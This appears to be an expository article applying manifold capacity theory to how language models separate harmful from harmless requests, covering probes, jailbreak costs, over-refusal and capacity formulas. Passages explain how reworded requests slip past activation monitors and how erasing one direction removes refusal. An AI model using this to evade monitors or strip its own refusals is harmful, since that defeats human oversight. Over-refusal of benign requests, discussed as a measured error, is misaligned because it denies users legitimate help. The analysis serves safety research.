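# What manifold capacity theory predicts about the separability and fragility of refusal

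## Refusal, jailbreaks and reading a model's activations

Manifold capacity theory is a mathematical theory from computational neuroscience. Each class of stimuli, such as all views of a dog or all views of a cat, forms a cloud of points in the activity of a network of neurons. The theory relates the size and shape of these clouds to how easily a simple classifier can tell the classes apart. A large language model refuses when it declines a request, usually because its developer trained it to treat such requests as harmful. Harmful and harmless requests also form clouds of points inside the model, so the theory should bear on how well the two separate and how easily the separation fails. As of December 2026, however, nobody appears to have published a measurement of manifold capacity on refusal.

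### How models come to refuse

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus. The resulting base model has little tendency to refuse requests. Developers then put it through post-training, which includes several methods that can each teach it to refuse. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates sample answers. In preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and a scoring system rewards the good ones.

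Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) measured the size of the effect in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* by training three small base models to refuse. For fine-tuning, they mixed 16,000 ordinary prompts with 4,000 from a safety dataset. They tested each model on 420 harmful prompts, some asked directly and the rest disguised in one of six ways. For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer, was 65.5% in the base model, 34.3% after supervised fine-tuning and 1.2% after preference optimisation.

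Studies differ in what they count as a refusal. The plainest case is a sentence of apology and nothing else, which Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) call a hard refusal in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. Many studies search the answer for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", which misses evasive answers. Under the stricter instructions given to human raters in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a reply that looks helpful but withholds the core of what the user wanted is also a refusal. Refusal rates can therefore differ between studies even if the models behave identically.

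Yuan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, also explain why the company moved away from hard refusals. OpenAI had trained earlier models to treat every request as either safe or unsafe, based on the user's apparent intent. In one example, two prompts ask for the same figures for firing a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 answered the one that reads like an engineering exercise and refused the one that opens with "Tell me how to". For GPT-5, OpenAI instead rewarded the product of a safety score and a helpfulness score, so a model can earn reward by giving a general answer that leaves out the dangerous detail. Manifold capacity theory fits the older training better, because it describes the separation of two classes, and under the newer training the model's behaviour comes in degrees.

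### Jailbreaks and over-refusal

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for any technique that gets past a developer's safeguards, which include input and output filters as well as refusal training.

Some models are much harder to jailbreak than others. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, ran the same automated attacks against four leading systems and estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. An attack that worked in every domain cost $58 for Grok 4.5. The testers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated the cost at more than $14,000. Those figures are for an attacker who makes little effort, and experts with more time have done better. According to the UK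 AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, its team found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, though one model took about 40 times as much expert effort as another released six months earlier. Both sets of tests covered safeguards as a whole, so neither separately measures how robust the model's own refusal is.

The opposite error is over-refusal, the rejection of a harmless request that resembles a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, a routine operation on a computer program. Two standard test sets are XSTest, which has 250 handwritten safe prompts, and OR-Bench, which has 80,000 prompts that seem toxic but are benign. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), which builds on OR-Bench, notes that XSTest's creators traced many false refusals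 to models overreacting to particular words.

Training against one error often increases the other. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, fine-tuning raised Llama's over-refusal on XSTest from 6.0% to 59.6%, and preference optimisation raised it to 34.4%. But the size of this trade-off varies. When they fine-tuned Google's Gemma-2-9B on examples that reason about whether a request is safe before answering, attack success fell from 72.1% to 7.9% while over-refusal stayed below 1%. Large commercial models do even better on their developers' own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the model gave a harmless response to 94.67% of harmful requests and refused none of the benign ones. With the instructions that Anthropic adds on its consumer site, it gave a harmless response to 99.53% of harmful requests and refused 0.34% of benign ones. These over-refusal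 rates are not comparable with those on XSTest, because Anthropic's benign prompts were on sensitive subjects, whereas XSTest's were chosen to provoke mistaken refusals.

### Activations and the residual stream

Researchers look at a model's internal numbers to see where it might separate the two kinds of request. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Nearly all current models are transformers, in which each layer has an attention part that moves information between tokens and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) that processes each token's vector separately.

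Each layer reads the vector it receives, computes something from it and adds the result back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. At any depth it is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added, and it carries information from each layer to later ones. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

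Here, an activation is the vector that a model computes at one layer and one token position. A single request yields many activations, so a researcher has to choose which to study. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026), a study of content filters, recorded the residual stream at 64 combinations of layer and position: the input to each of 32 layers, at the last token of the content under test and the last token of the whole prompt. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) concentrated on the formatting tokens that follow the user's instruction, where the model has seen the whole request but has not begun to answer. At a given layer and position, each request is one point in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A few hundred harmful requests form one cloud of points, and a few hundred harmless requests form another.

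### Linear readouts and probes

A linear readout is one of the simplest ways to sort such points. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. The points whose sum equals the threshold form a flat boundary called a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three.

Imagine a toy model whose activations have only two numbers, *a* and *b*, and a readout with the weights 0.6 and 0.8. Eight requests might look like this:

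| Request | Activation (*a*, *b*) | Score, 0.6*a* + 0.8*b* |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | (2, 0) | 1.2 |
| Harmless | (1, 1) | 1.4 |
| Harmless | (0, 2) | 1.6 |
| Harmless | (2, 1) | 2.0 |
| Harmful | (5, 5) | 7.0 |
| Harmful | (4, 7) | 8.0 |
| Harmful | (7, 5) | 8.2 |
| Harmful | (6, 6) | 8.4 |

With a threshold of 4.5, the readout sorts all eight points correctly. The squares of the two weights add up to 1, so a difference in score equals the distance measured perpendicular to the boundary. The nearest harmless point, (2, 1), and the nearest harmful point, (5, 5), each lie 2.5 from the boundary. This distance from the boundary to the nearest point of either cloud is the margin. No other line has a larger margin here, because the two points are only 5 apart.

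A linear probe is a linear readout that researchers fit to a model's activations using labelled examples. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the popularity of probes to studies between 2015 and 2018 that tested whether grammatical categories or sentence length could be recovered from a layer's activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how probes have since gone from diagnostic tools to active safety monitors, and attributes much of their appeal to how little computation they add, since they reuse activations the model has already computed. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic's researchers score every token of an answer as the model writes it, and average the scores over neighbouring tokens so that one stray high score does not flag the whole reply.

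A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. A probe might separate harmful from harmless requests perfectly along a direction that has no influence on whether the model refuses.

Probes are usually measured by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen harmful input scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the toy example every harmful score exceeds every harmless score, so the AUROC is 1. We then add a harmful request in mild language at (3, 2), which scores 3.4, and the harmless question about killing a Python process at (4, 4), which scores 5.6. The readout now ranks 24 of the 25 pairs of a harmful and a harmless request correctly, so the AUROC is 0.96. At the threshold of 4.5, however, it misses one of the five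 harmful requests and flags one of the five harmless ones.

Real detectors can show a much wider gap. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that a deployed classifier with an AUROC of 0.94 caught 30% of harmful inputs when its threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless ones.

### Separability and three kinds of fragility

Two clouds of points are linearly separable if some hyperplane has one cloud entirely on one side and the other entirely on the other. Whether they are separable depends on which points are included. The eight original requests are separable, but the full ten are not, because the harmless point (4, 4) lies inside the triangle formed by the harmful points (3, 2), (4, 7) and (7, 5), so no straight line can separate it from all three.

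Fragility is a looser word, and in writing about refusal it covers at least three different failures.

One kind of fragility appears with new inputs, when the readout stays fixed and requests unlike those used to fit it land on the wrong side, as the two later requests in the toy example did. Something similar happens in language models. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) rewrote 647 harmful requests at three levels of bluntness while keeping their intent the same. The internal signs of harmfulness weakened as the wording softened, and the requests affected were the ones the model went on to answer. Probes also flag harmless requests. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), they flagged between 29% and 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful, in a set independent of the training data. The paper also found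 that a threshold set on one dataset did not suit another. AUROC cannot reveal that problem because it depends only on how the scores are ranked. If every score in the toy example dropped by 3, the AUROC would not change, but the harmful request at (5, 5) would fall below the threshold.

A correctly classified request is fragile when its activation lies close to the readout's boundary, because a small push can then carry it across. The effect of a push depends on its direction as well as its length. Moving the point (5, 5) by 3 units straight towards the line lowers its score from 7 to 4, and the readout then classifies it as harmless. Moving it 5 units parallel to the line, to (9, 2), leaves the score at 7. Researchers can push activations directly by adding a chosen vector while the model runs, a technique known as steering, which Nguyen and colleagues used to move models towards refusal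 or compliance. An attacker who can only type has to find words that produce the shift, and a small change in wording need not produce a small change in the activation.

How easily refusal can be removed depends on how many directions it relies on. Suppose someone erases every toy activation's component along the direction (0.6, 0.8). All scores become zero, leaving only each point's position along the line, where the clouds overlap. The two nearest points, (2, 1) and (5, 5), land on the same spot. The margin of 2.5 didn't prevent this because the clouds differed only in the erased direction. A real model has thousands of other directions, and some may carry the same distinction, so whether refusal survives has to be tested. Arditi and colleagues found that erasing a single direction was enough to stop most refusals in 13 open chat models. They measured behaviour, so harmful and harmless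 requests might still be perfectly separable in what is left of the activations, even though the model no longer acts on the difference.

One of these failures can occur without the others, so evidence of one is weak evidence of another. A readout with a wide margin on familiar prompts may do badly on unfamiliar ones, and a model that refuses every disguised request in a test set may still stop refusing after one edit to its internals.

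### A theory built for perception

Neuroscientists encountered the problem of separating clouds when studying vision. The same dog produces different patterns of brain activity when seen from different angles and distances, and even the same picture shown twice produces slightly different patterns. Each kind of object therefore corresponds to a cloud of patterns. Chung and Abbott (2021), in *Neural population geometry*, describe recognizing dogs and cats as separating a dog cloud from a cat cloud, which is easy if a hyperplane can separate them and harder if the boundary must curve. Such a cloud is usually called a manifold, although Chung and Abbott point out that real data often fail the strict mathematical definition.

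The idea is that successive stages of the visual system "untangle" these clouds until a linear readout can divide them. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) explains that manifold capacity theory models a neuron further along the pathway as a linear classifier and measures how many classes it could separate for a given number of dimensions. Clouds are easier to separate when they are small and spread in few directions. Size and number of directions can also trade off, so clouds with different shapes may be equally easy to separate.

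Manifold capacity theory is useful for studying refusal because it addresses how hard two classes are to separate, not only whether they can be separated, and relates that difficulty to measurable features of each class's cloud of activations. Transformers are a plausible place to apply it, since every layer begins by taking weighted sums of the residual stream. But the layers then apply non-linear operations to those sums, and refusal may not depend on a single linear readout. The theory was also built for many categories of object, while refusal involves two, and the border between them is set by a developer's policy that can change from one model to the next. Chung and Abbott list uses of the theory on networks for object recognition, speech recognition and language prediction. Applying it to refusal is an extension by analogy that rests largely on inference, and its support has to come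 from evidence gathered for other purposes.

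## How manifold capacity theory works

The theory grew out of an older problem about single points. P points in a space of N dimensions can be labelled plus or minus in 2^P ways. The problem is to count the labellings for which some hyperplane through the origin puts every plus point on one side and every minus point on the other.

### Cover's count

Thomas Cover solved the problem in 1965. If C(P, N) is the number of separable labellings, Cover's theorem gives

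C(P, N) = 2 × [(P−1 choose 0) + (P−1 choose 1) + … + (P−1 choose N−1)]

where "n choose k" is the number of ways to pick k items from n.

*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) sets out the proof, which adds one point at a time. Suppose a new point is added to P points that already have a separable labelling. If some hyperplane that realises the labelling passes through the new point, a tiny rotation can put the point on either side, so the old labelling extends to two new ones. Otherwise the point can have only one label, and the old labelling extends to one. Forcing a hyperplane through a given point removes one dimension, so C(P, N−1) of the old labellings extend in two ways. Hence C(P+1, N) = C(P, N) + C(P, N−1), and the formula follows.

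In two dimensions, a line through the origin can separate 6 of the 8 labellings of three points, and 8 of the 16 labellings of four. For P points in N dimensions, every labelling is separable while P is at most N, and exactly half are separable when P = 2N. The separable fraction falls more sharply around P = 2N as the number of dimensions grows. In 10 dimensions, 91% of the labellings of 15 points are separable, compared with 15% for 25 points. In 100 dimensions, the fraction is above 99.99% for 150 points and below 0.1% for 250. *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) describes the limit as a step function. The separable fraction drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as P/N passes 2, so physicists call 2 the capacity of a linear readout for points.

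The count requires the points to be in general position, meaning that no set of N or fewer points is linearly dependent. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes that data can violate this condition, for example by lying in a union of two linear subspaces.

### Capacity with a margin

Cover's theorem counts a labelling as separable even if the hyperplane only just clears the nearest point. The physicist Elizabeth Gardner asked in 1988 how many points a readout can sort when each must lie at least a given distance from the hyperplane. According to *Simplified derivations for high-dimensional convex learning problems* (2024), Gardner's insight was to study the volume of all the weight vectors that do the job. Each new point rules out some of them, and capacity is the load P/N at which the volume shrinks to zero. The result is

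1/α₀(κ) = ∫ (κ − t)² φ(t) dt, for t from −∞ to κ

where α₀ is the capacity for points, κ is the required margin and φ is the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A point at distance 1 from the origin typically lies about 1/√N from a randomly chosen hyperplane, and κ expresses the margin as a multiple of that distance.

With no margin the integral is 1/2, which gives Cover's capacity of 2. A margin of κ = 1 cuts capacity to 0.52, and κ = 2 cuts it to 0.20. For large margins, capacity falls roughly as 1/κ². This formula reappears in the theory of clouds because separating clouds resembles separating their centres with a large margin.

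### From points to clouds

In *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (2017), Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky replaced each point with a manifold. All points in a manifold share a label, and the hyperplane must put the whole manifold on the correct side. The manifold's convex hull, meaning its points and everything between them, is then on that side too. The theory therefore works with convex hulls and applies equally to smooth surfaces and finite samples. P now stands for the number of manifolds, and capacity α is the largest P/N at which randomly labelled manifolds are separable with high probability.

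Two extreme cases bound the answer. Suppose each manifold spreads in D_full directions. If it shrinks to its centre, the problem is Cover's, and 1/α = 1/2. If it grows until it fills its whole subspace, the hyperplane has to run parallel to every direction of spread, or it would cut through the manifold. P manifolds then use up P × D_full dimensions. That leaves N − P × D_full dimensions in which to separate P points, and by Cover's result this works until P reaches twice that number. Solving for N/P gives 1/2 + D_full. At zero margin, then,

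1/2 ≤ 1/α ≤ 1/2 + D_full

For manifolds that spread in 100 directions, capacity could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 2. To find the capacity for a given manifold shape, Chung and colleagues assumed that the manifolds point in independent random directions, that their labels are random, and that P and N both grow without limit while their ratio stays fixed. They then used the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous in general, and checked the results against simulations.

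The resulting formula looks at one manifold at a time. The readout's weight vector is a sum of contributions, one from each manifold. Seen from a single manifold, the contributions of all the others act like random noise, which a vector T of independent Gaussian numbers can represent. T has one component for the manifold's centre and one for each direction of spread. Sometimes T alone already puts the whole manifold on the correct side. If not, the manifold's own contribution has to correct it. Capacity depends on the size of the smallest correction that works:

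1/α = average over T of F(T), where F(T) = min |V − T|² subject to V·S ≥ κ for every point S of the manifold

V is the corrected vector. For a single point and zero margin, T is one number. Half the time T is positive and needs no correction. Otherwise the correction is T², so the average correction is 1/2, as it should be.

The average squared correction equals 1/α because the weight vector has a fixed squared length of N. At capacity, the squared corrections of the P manifolds add up to N, so their average is N/P, or 1/α. When manifolds need larger corrections, fewer can be separated in N dimensions.

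### Anchor points

The correction always lies along the direction of a single point in the manifold's convex hull, which Chung and colleagues call the anchor point. If each manifold were replaced by its anchor point, the best hyperplane would stay the same. A manifold's anchor point moves when the other manifolds move, so the theory works with a distribution of anchor points, one for each draw of T.

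Where the anchor point lies depends on how the manifold meets the margin plane, the plane at the required distance κ from the hyperplane:

| Kind of manifold | Contact with the margin plane | Anchor point |
|---|---|---|
| Interior | None; the manifold contributes nothing to the weight vector | By convention, the closest point to the plane |
| Touching | One point | That point, on the boundary of the hull |
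| Partially supporting | An edge or a face | Inside that edge or face |
| Fully supporting | The entire manifold lies in the plane | Inside the hull |

Small manifolds are nearly all interior or touching. As they grow, the other two kinds become more common. Manifolds with smooth, rounded hulls are never partially supporting, because they have no flat faces. A finite sample of activations has a hull with corners and faces, so all four kinds can occur.

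### Radius, dimension and the equivalent ball

Two averages over the anchor points summarise a manifold's shape. Both use the distance from the origin to the manifold's centre as the unit of length. The effective radius R is the root-mean-square distance of the anchor points from the centre. The effective dimension D is the average of (t·ŝ)², where t is the component of T along the directions of spread and ŝ is the unit vector from the centre towards the anchor point.

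For a small ball, the anchor point lies directly opposite t, so (t·ŝ)² is the squared length of t, which averages D_full. An elongated manifold has a smaller D because its anchor points cluster near the ends of its long axes. Chung and colleagues give the example of an ellipsoid that spreads in 200 directions, ten of them ten times as long as the rest. When the ellipsoid is small, its effective dimension is about 14. As it grows relative to its distance from the origin, the short directions begin to matter and D rises towards 200. Effective dimension therefore depends on the manifold's position as well as its spread, unlike a dimension computed from the manifold's variance alone.

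When D is above roughly 5, these two numbers are enough to predict capacity. The manifold behaves almost like a ball with the same R and D:

α(κ) ≈ α₀((κ + R√D) / √(1 + R²))

The term R√D is the extra margin the centre needs to keep the manifold's most exposed point on the correct side. The denominator rescales the margin because anchor points lie further from the origin than centres do.

If R√D is large, the formula becomes simpler. Set κ to zero and use the rule that α₀ falls as 1/κ² for large margins. Then α ≈ (1 + R²)/(R²D), or

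α ≈ (1 + 1/R²) / D

The table compares the two formulas for D = 25 and zero margin.

| R | R√D | α from the ball formula | α from the simpler formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.96 | 4.04 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.074 | 0.080 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.048 | 0.050 |

The simpler formula works well in the lower rows but fails in the first, where its estimate exceeds the upper limit of 2. Under this formula, halving D always doubles the estimated capacity, while halving R from 2 to 1 raises it by only 60%. Changing the radius makes almost no difference for clouds much wider than their distance from the origin. For small clouds, where only the ball formula applies, capacity depends mainly on the product R√D, so halving the radius raises capacity about as much as cutting the dimension to a quarter.

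### Unequal labels

So far plus and minus labels have been equally common. If only a small fraction f of the manifolds have a plus label, a readout can do better by moving its hyperplane away from the origin. Most manifolds then fall on the minus side without any correction, and only the few plus manifolds need a large one. For a shift of b, Chung and colleagues obtain

1/α = f/α(κ + b) + (1 − f)/α(κ − b)

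and choose the b that gives the highest capacity. For single points, this raises capacity from 2 to about 3.9 when one label in ten is a plus, and to about 19 when it is one in a hundred.

Rare labels help only while the manifolds are small enough that f × R² is well below 1, with R measured as it would be for a small manifold of the same shape. When f × R² is well above 1, the hyperplane again has to run nearly parallel to every direction of spread, and capacity drops to about 1/D_full. Here f is a fraction of manifolds, not of the points inside them. A dataset with a hundred times as many harmless requests as harmful ones still has one cloud of each kind, so it does not get this benefit.

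### Correlated clouds

Real classes rarely point in independent directions. Wakhloo, Sussman and Chung (2022), in *Linear Classification of Neural Manifolds with Correlated Variability*, extended the theory to manifolds whose centres or directions of spread are correlated. For spheres of a given dimension and zero margin, they found that capacity depends only on the ratio

r√(1 − λ) / (r₀√(1 − ψ))

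where r is the radius, r₀ the distance of the centres from the origin, λ the correlation between the directions of spread and ψ the correlation between the centres. The lower the ratio, the higher the capacity.

Correlation between centres therefore lowers capacity, just as moving every sphere closer to the origin would. With ψ = 0.75, capacity is what it would be for uncorrelated spheres at half the distance. Correlation between the directions of spread raises capacity in the same way as shrinking the spheres, because a hyperplane has to avoid fewer directions when the manifolds spread in the same ones. λ = 0.75 is equivalent to halving the radius, and as λ approaches 1, spheres become as easy to separate as points. Wakhloo and colleagues also showed that the 2017 formula for uncorrelated manifolds becomes less accurate as correlations grow.

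### Two given clouds

All of these results describe the typical behaviour of many manifolds with random labels, but someone who studies refusal has two particular clouds with known labels. *Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency Reveals Structure and Computation in Neural Populations* (Chou, Kim and colleagues, 2024) introduces a framework for such cases, called GLUE. It keeps the clouds and their labels fixed and uses a random projection as the source of randomness.

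A random projection maps the N-dimensional space onto a randomly chosen subspace of fewer dimensions. Two clouds separable in the full space may overlap after the projection. The critical dimension, N_crit, is the smallest number of dimensions in which they remain separable at least half the time. Capacity is α = P/N_crit, where P is the number of clouds, or 2/N_crit for two clouds. Capacity is therefore higher when a readout can tell the clouds apart in fewer random dimensions.

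A formula gives N_crit without the need to test projections one by one. The weight vectors that separate two clouds form a cone, since any positive multiple of a separating vector also separates them. The clouds stay separable after a projection if the random subspace contains a vector from this cone. Integral geometry, the study of random shapes and their intersections, gives the probability that it does. Chou and colleagues used ideas from this field and from convex optimisation to derive a formula that depends only on the data points and their labels. On several sets of neural recordings, it matched simulated capacity much better than earlier formulas did.

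The calculation has five steps:

1. Multiply every point in one cloud by +1 and every point in the other by −1. All sums of these signed points with weights of zero or more form a cone.
2. Draw a vector t of N independent Gaussian numbers.
3. Find the vector in the cone that lies closest to t. This is a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem that ordinary software can solve.
4. Record the squared length of that closest vector. The weights that produced it also give an anchor point for each cloud, as a weighted average of the cloud's points.
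5. Repeat with new draws of t. The average squared length is N_crit.

In the earlier toy example, the line 0.6*a* + 0.8*b* = 4.5 separates the eight requests into harmful and harmless, but no line through the origin can, because the harmless request at (1, 1) and the harmful one at (5, 5) lie in the same direction from the origin. Here the cone of signed points covers the whole plane, so every t is its own closest vector and the average squared length is 2, the dimension of the space.

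Subtracting (3.5, 3), a point on the separating line, from all eight activations makes the line pass through the origin. The signed points then form a wedge of about 67 degrees, whose edges pass through (3.5, 1) and (0.5, 4). The draw t = (1, 1) falls inside the wedge and contributes its full squared length of 2. For t = (1, −1), the closest vector lies on the lower edge and contributes its squared length of 0.47. For t = (−1, −1), the closest vector is the origin, which contributes 0. The average over many draws is 0.87, so capacity is about 2.3. Because the formula gives an average, N_crit need not be a whole number.

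The shift completely changed the answer without changing the distance between any two requests. Measured capacity therefore depends on where the origin lies, so researchers have to report how they centred the data.

Measured capacity also depends on the number of sampled points. Adding a point can only widen the cone, so N_crit can rise but not fall as the sample grows, and it cannot exceed the total number of points. Capacities are therefore comparable only if the samples are the same size. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, drew 50 points from each class and analysed the classes in pairs, so N_crit could not exceed 100. They also preprocessed the data to make sure that the clouds were separable.

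### What effective utility adds

GLUE breaks N_crit down into three measures:

N_crit = P·D / (Ψ·(1 + 1/R²))

Inverting this gives α = Ψ(1 + 1/R²)/D, which is the simpler 2017 formula multiplied by a new factor, the effective utility Ψ. GLUE computes R and D from its own anchor points, so both values reflect correlations between the clouds. For uncorrelated random spheres, they equal the true radius and dimension.

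The definitions use three averages over the draws of t, called A, B and C. A is the average squared length from step 5, which is N_crit itself. B is the average squared length of the projection of t onto the directions in which the anchor points deviate from their mean positions. C is a reduced version of B that gives the deviations less weight when the centres are far from the origin. Then D = B/P, R = √(C/(B − C)) and Ψ = C/A. Substituting these into the formula cancels B and C and leaves only A, so the formula is exact by construction. It shows which features of the clouds account for a given N_crit, but it does not test the theory.

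Ψ ranges from 0 to 1, and *Diagnosing Generalization Failures* (2026) describes it as a measure of how efficiently a network has compressed its clouds. If a network compresses the clouds further without making them more separable, Ψ falls. Clouds with a low Ψ can still be easy to separate. When clouds collapse to single points, Ψ and the radius R both approach 0, but the term 1/R² becomes so large that capacity stays high. In the first row of the table above, a Ψ of about 0.24 would account for the difference between the simpler formula's 4.04 and the ball formula's 0.96.

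*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reports a test of GLUE on two synthetic clouds of 200 points each in 1,000 dimensions. GLUE's estimates of radius and dimension followed the true values, and N_crit rose steadily with both. N_crit also rose as the centres became more aligned. Greater alignment between the directions of spread raised N_crit too, but had the opposite effect on the randomly labelled spheres that Wakhloo and colleagues analysed. The sign of this effect evidently depends on the set-up, so it may differ between versions of the theory.

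### Average case and best case

A support vector machine (SVM) finds the hyperplane with the largest margin, using every dimension of the space. Only the points nearest the hyperplane, called support vectors, determine the result. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* describes GLUE's anchor points similarly, as the support vectors of one random projection. Capacity therefore measures average separability over many random projections of the data, rather than the best-case separability that an SVM measures.

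The SVM's margin can stay the same while GLUE's N_crit changes greatly. Suppose the centres of two clouds lie directly opposite each other, each one unit from a hyperplane, and the clouds spread only parallel to it. The margin is 1 however far they spread. GLUE's formula gives an N_crit of 0.5 if both clouds are single points, and about 96 if both are balls of radius 5 in the same 100 directions. The best readout is equally good in both cases, but a readout restricted to 20 random dimensions would nearly always separate the points and nearly always fail to separate the balls.

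Low capacity indicates that most random projections of the activations fail to separate the classes, so a readout has to find the right direction. It is still compatible with perfect classification, because a trained network does not use random projections, and its later layers can learn to use the one direction that works.

### Assumptions

The versions of the theory differ in what they take for granted.

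| | Chung and colleagues | Wakhloo and colleagues | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Random | Random | Chosen by the researcher |
| Orientation of the manifolds | Random and independent | Random, with Gaussian correlations | Taken from the data |
| Number of manifolds | Very large | Very large | Any number, including two |
| Hyperplane | Through the origin, except with unequal labels | Through the origin | Through the origin |

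The third row matters most for refusal. The 2017 results hold in the limit of infinitely many manifolds, so with only two clouds they can offer intuition but no guarantee. GLUE removes that limitation and most of the others. It still requires the hyperplane to pass through the origin, but a researcher can get around this by centring the data or adding a constant coordinate to every activation.

The 2017 theory also assumes that each manifold spreads in far fewer directions than the space has, but this assumption seems to matter less in practice. Chung and colleagues tested it on ellipsoids modelled on one class of images in a vision network. The ellipsoids spread in 1,023 of 1,024 dimensions, and the theory's predictions still agreed with simulations.

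All versions of the theory assume that the clouds are separable. Chung and colleagues note that noise can make the clouds' tails overlap so that no hyperplane separates them without error, and that the theory would then need to be extended to allow some errors. A single mislabelled request can also make error-free separation impossible.

Capacity also does not show how well a readout fitted to one sample will do on new points. Chung and colleagues left that question to later work. The Kempner Institute's *How the Brain and AI Reuse Old Knowledge in New Situations*, a summary of more recent research by Chung, reports that the best geometry for generalisation changes during learning. Compressed, low-dimensional activity works best early on, and higher-dimensional activity becomes an advantage as experience accumulates.

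## What the theory predicts for refusal

Manifold capacity theory leads to four testable predictions about refusal, and related work on image recognition suggests a fifth. These appear to be new as predictions about refusal, except that *HARC* (2026), a paper on safety training, proposes part of Prediction 4 as a hypothesis.

### Two clouds or many

Before computing a capacity, a researcher must decide what counts as one manifold. The simplest choice is to put all harmful requests in one cloud and all harmless ones in another. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chun, Polo and Chung, 2026) makes the same choice for logic puzzles, with one cloud for "true" and one for "false". A single harmful cloud is likely to be wide. Its convex hull contains every mixture of a request for a bomb recipe and a request for a phishing email, so much of its spread reflects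 differences in topic.

The alternative is to give each topic, such as explosives, fraud, cookery or gardening, its own cloud and to treat refusal as one way of labelling these clouds plus or minus. *The Geometry of Prompting* (Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues, 2025) treated categories this way, with five clouds of sentences that expressed joy, sadness, fear, anger or surprise. Topic clouds are narrower, but a model often answers some requests on a topic and refuses others. For example, it may explain how a poison acts on the body but refuse to explain how to give it to someone unnoticed. That topic needs two clouds with nearby centres, and correlated centres tend to lower capacity.

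Sorting the harmful requests into topics doesn't change N_crit if the labels stay the same, because the calculation uses only the activations and their signs. It does change the capacity, α, which is the number of clouds divided by N_crit. With an N_crit of 22, α is 0.09 for two clouds and 0.91 for twenty. The radius, dimension and utility also change, because each topic now has its own centre. N_crit is therefore the safer number to compare across studies.

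The original theory of Chung and colleagues averages over all labellings, including one that groups explosives with cookery and fraud with gardening. That average measures how well a model separates topics rather than how well it separates what it should refuse, but it could serve as a baseline. In GLUE the researcher chooses the labellings, so the N_crit for refusal can be compared with the average for random labellings of the same topics. A much lower value for refusal would mean that the model's activations are organised around harmfulness as well as topic.

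Researchers must also choose whether to label requests by harmfulness or by whether the model refuses them. *HARC* found that the directions for harmfulness and refusal in Llama-3.1-8B diverge most in the late layers, so the choice of label could change the results there. The predictions below assume two clouds labelled by harmfulness.

### Prediction 1: probe accuracy saturates

*Linear probes will separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly at many layers. N_crit will still differ between those layers.*

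Each activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers. Suppose a researcher fits a linear probe to activations from 512 prompts, half of them harmful. Because there are fewer prompts than dimensions, Cover's theorem implies that the probe can fit any labels, even ones assigned by coin toss, provided the activations are in general position. Perfect accuracy on the training prompts is therefore almost no evidence of how the model represents harm.

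Accuracy on held-out prompts is more informative, since a probe trained on coin-toss labels would get only about half of them right. But it also has a ceiling, so if probes at ten layers all score 99%, their accuracy doesn't indicate which layer separates the clouds most easily.

N_crit has no such ceiling. Cover's theorem also gives a reference value for it, which is half the number of prompts. For example, exactly half the labellings of 512 points are separable in 256 dimensions, so random labels on 512 prompts give an average N_crit of 256. If harmful and harmless requests form distinct clouds, their N_crit should be far lower, even though a probe reaches 100% training accuracy on both the real and the random labels.

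Chun and colleagues give a practical reason to prefer capacity to probe accuracy. A probe's accuracy depends on choices such as the optimiser, the regularisation and when to stop training, whereas N_crit is computed directly from the labelled points. On their logic puzzles, probe accuracy stayed high long after capacity had fallen, which is a precedent for Prediction 1 on another task.

They also estimated that the activations varied in only about ten dimensions. Training accuracy is still a poor measure, because general position requires only that the activations be linearly independent, and minute differences in the remaining dimensions are enough for that. A probe that relies on those differences will have a tiny margin.

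Activations are not always in general position. For example, at the input to the first layer, the last formatting token usually has the same activation for every request, so no probe can separate the requests there. The first half of the prediction would be wrong if probes also failed to fit a few hundred distinct prompts at later layers. The second half would be wrong if N_crit barely varied among layers with near-perfect probes.

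### Prediction 2: smaller, flatter clouds are easier to separate

*N_crit will fall as the clouds' radius and dimension fall.*

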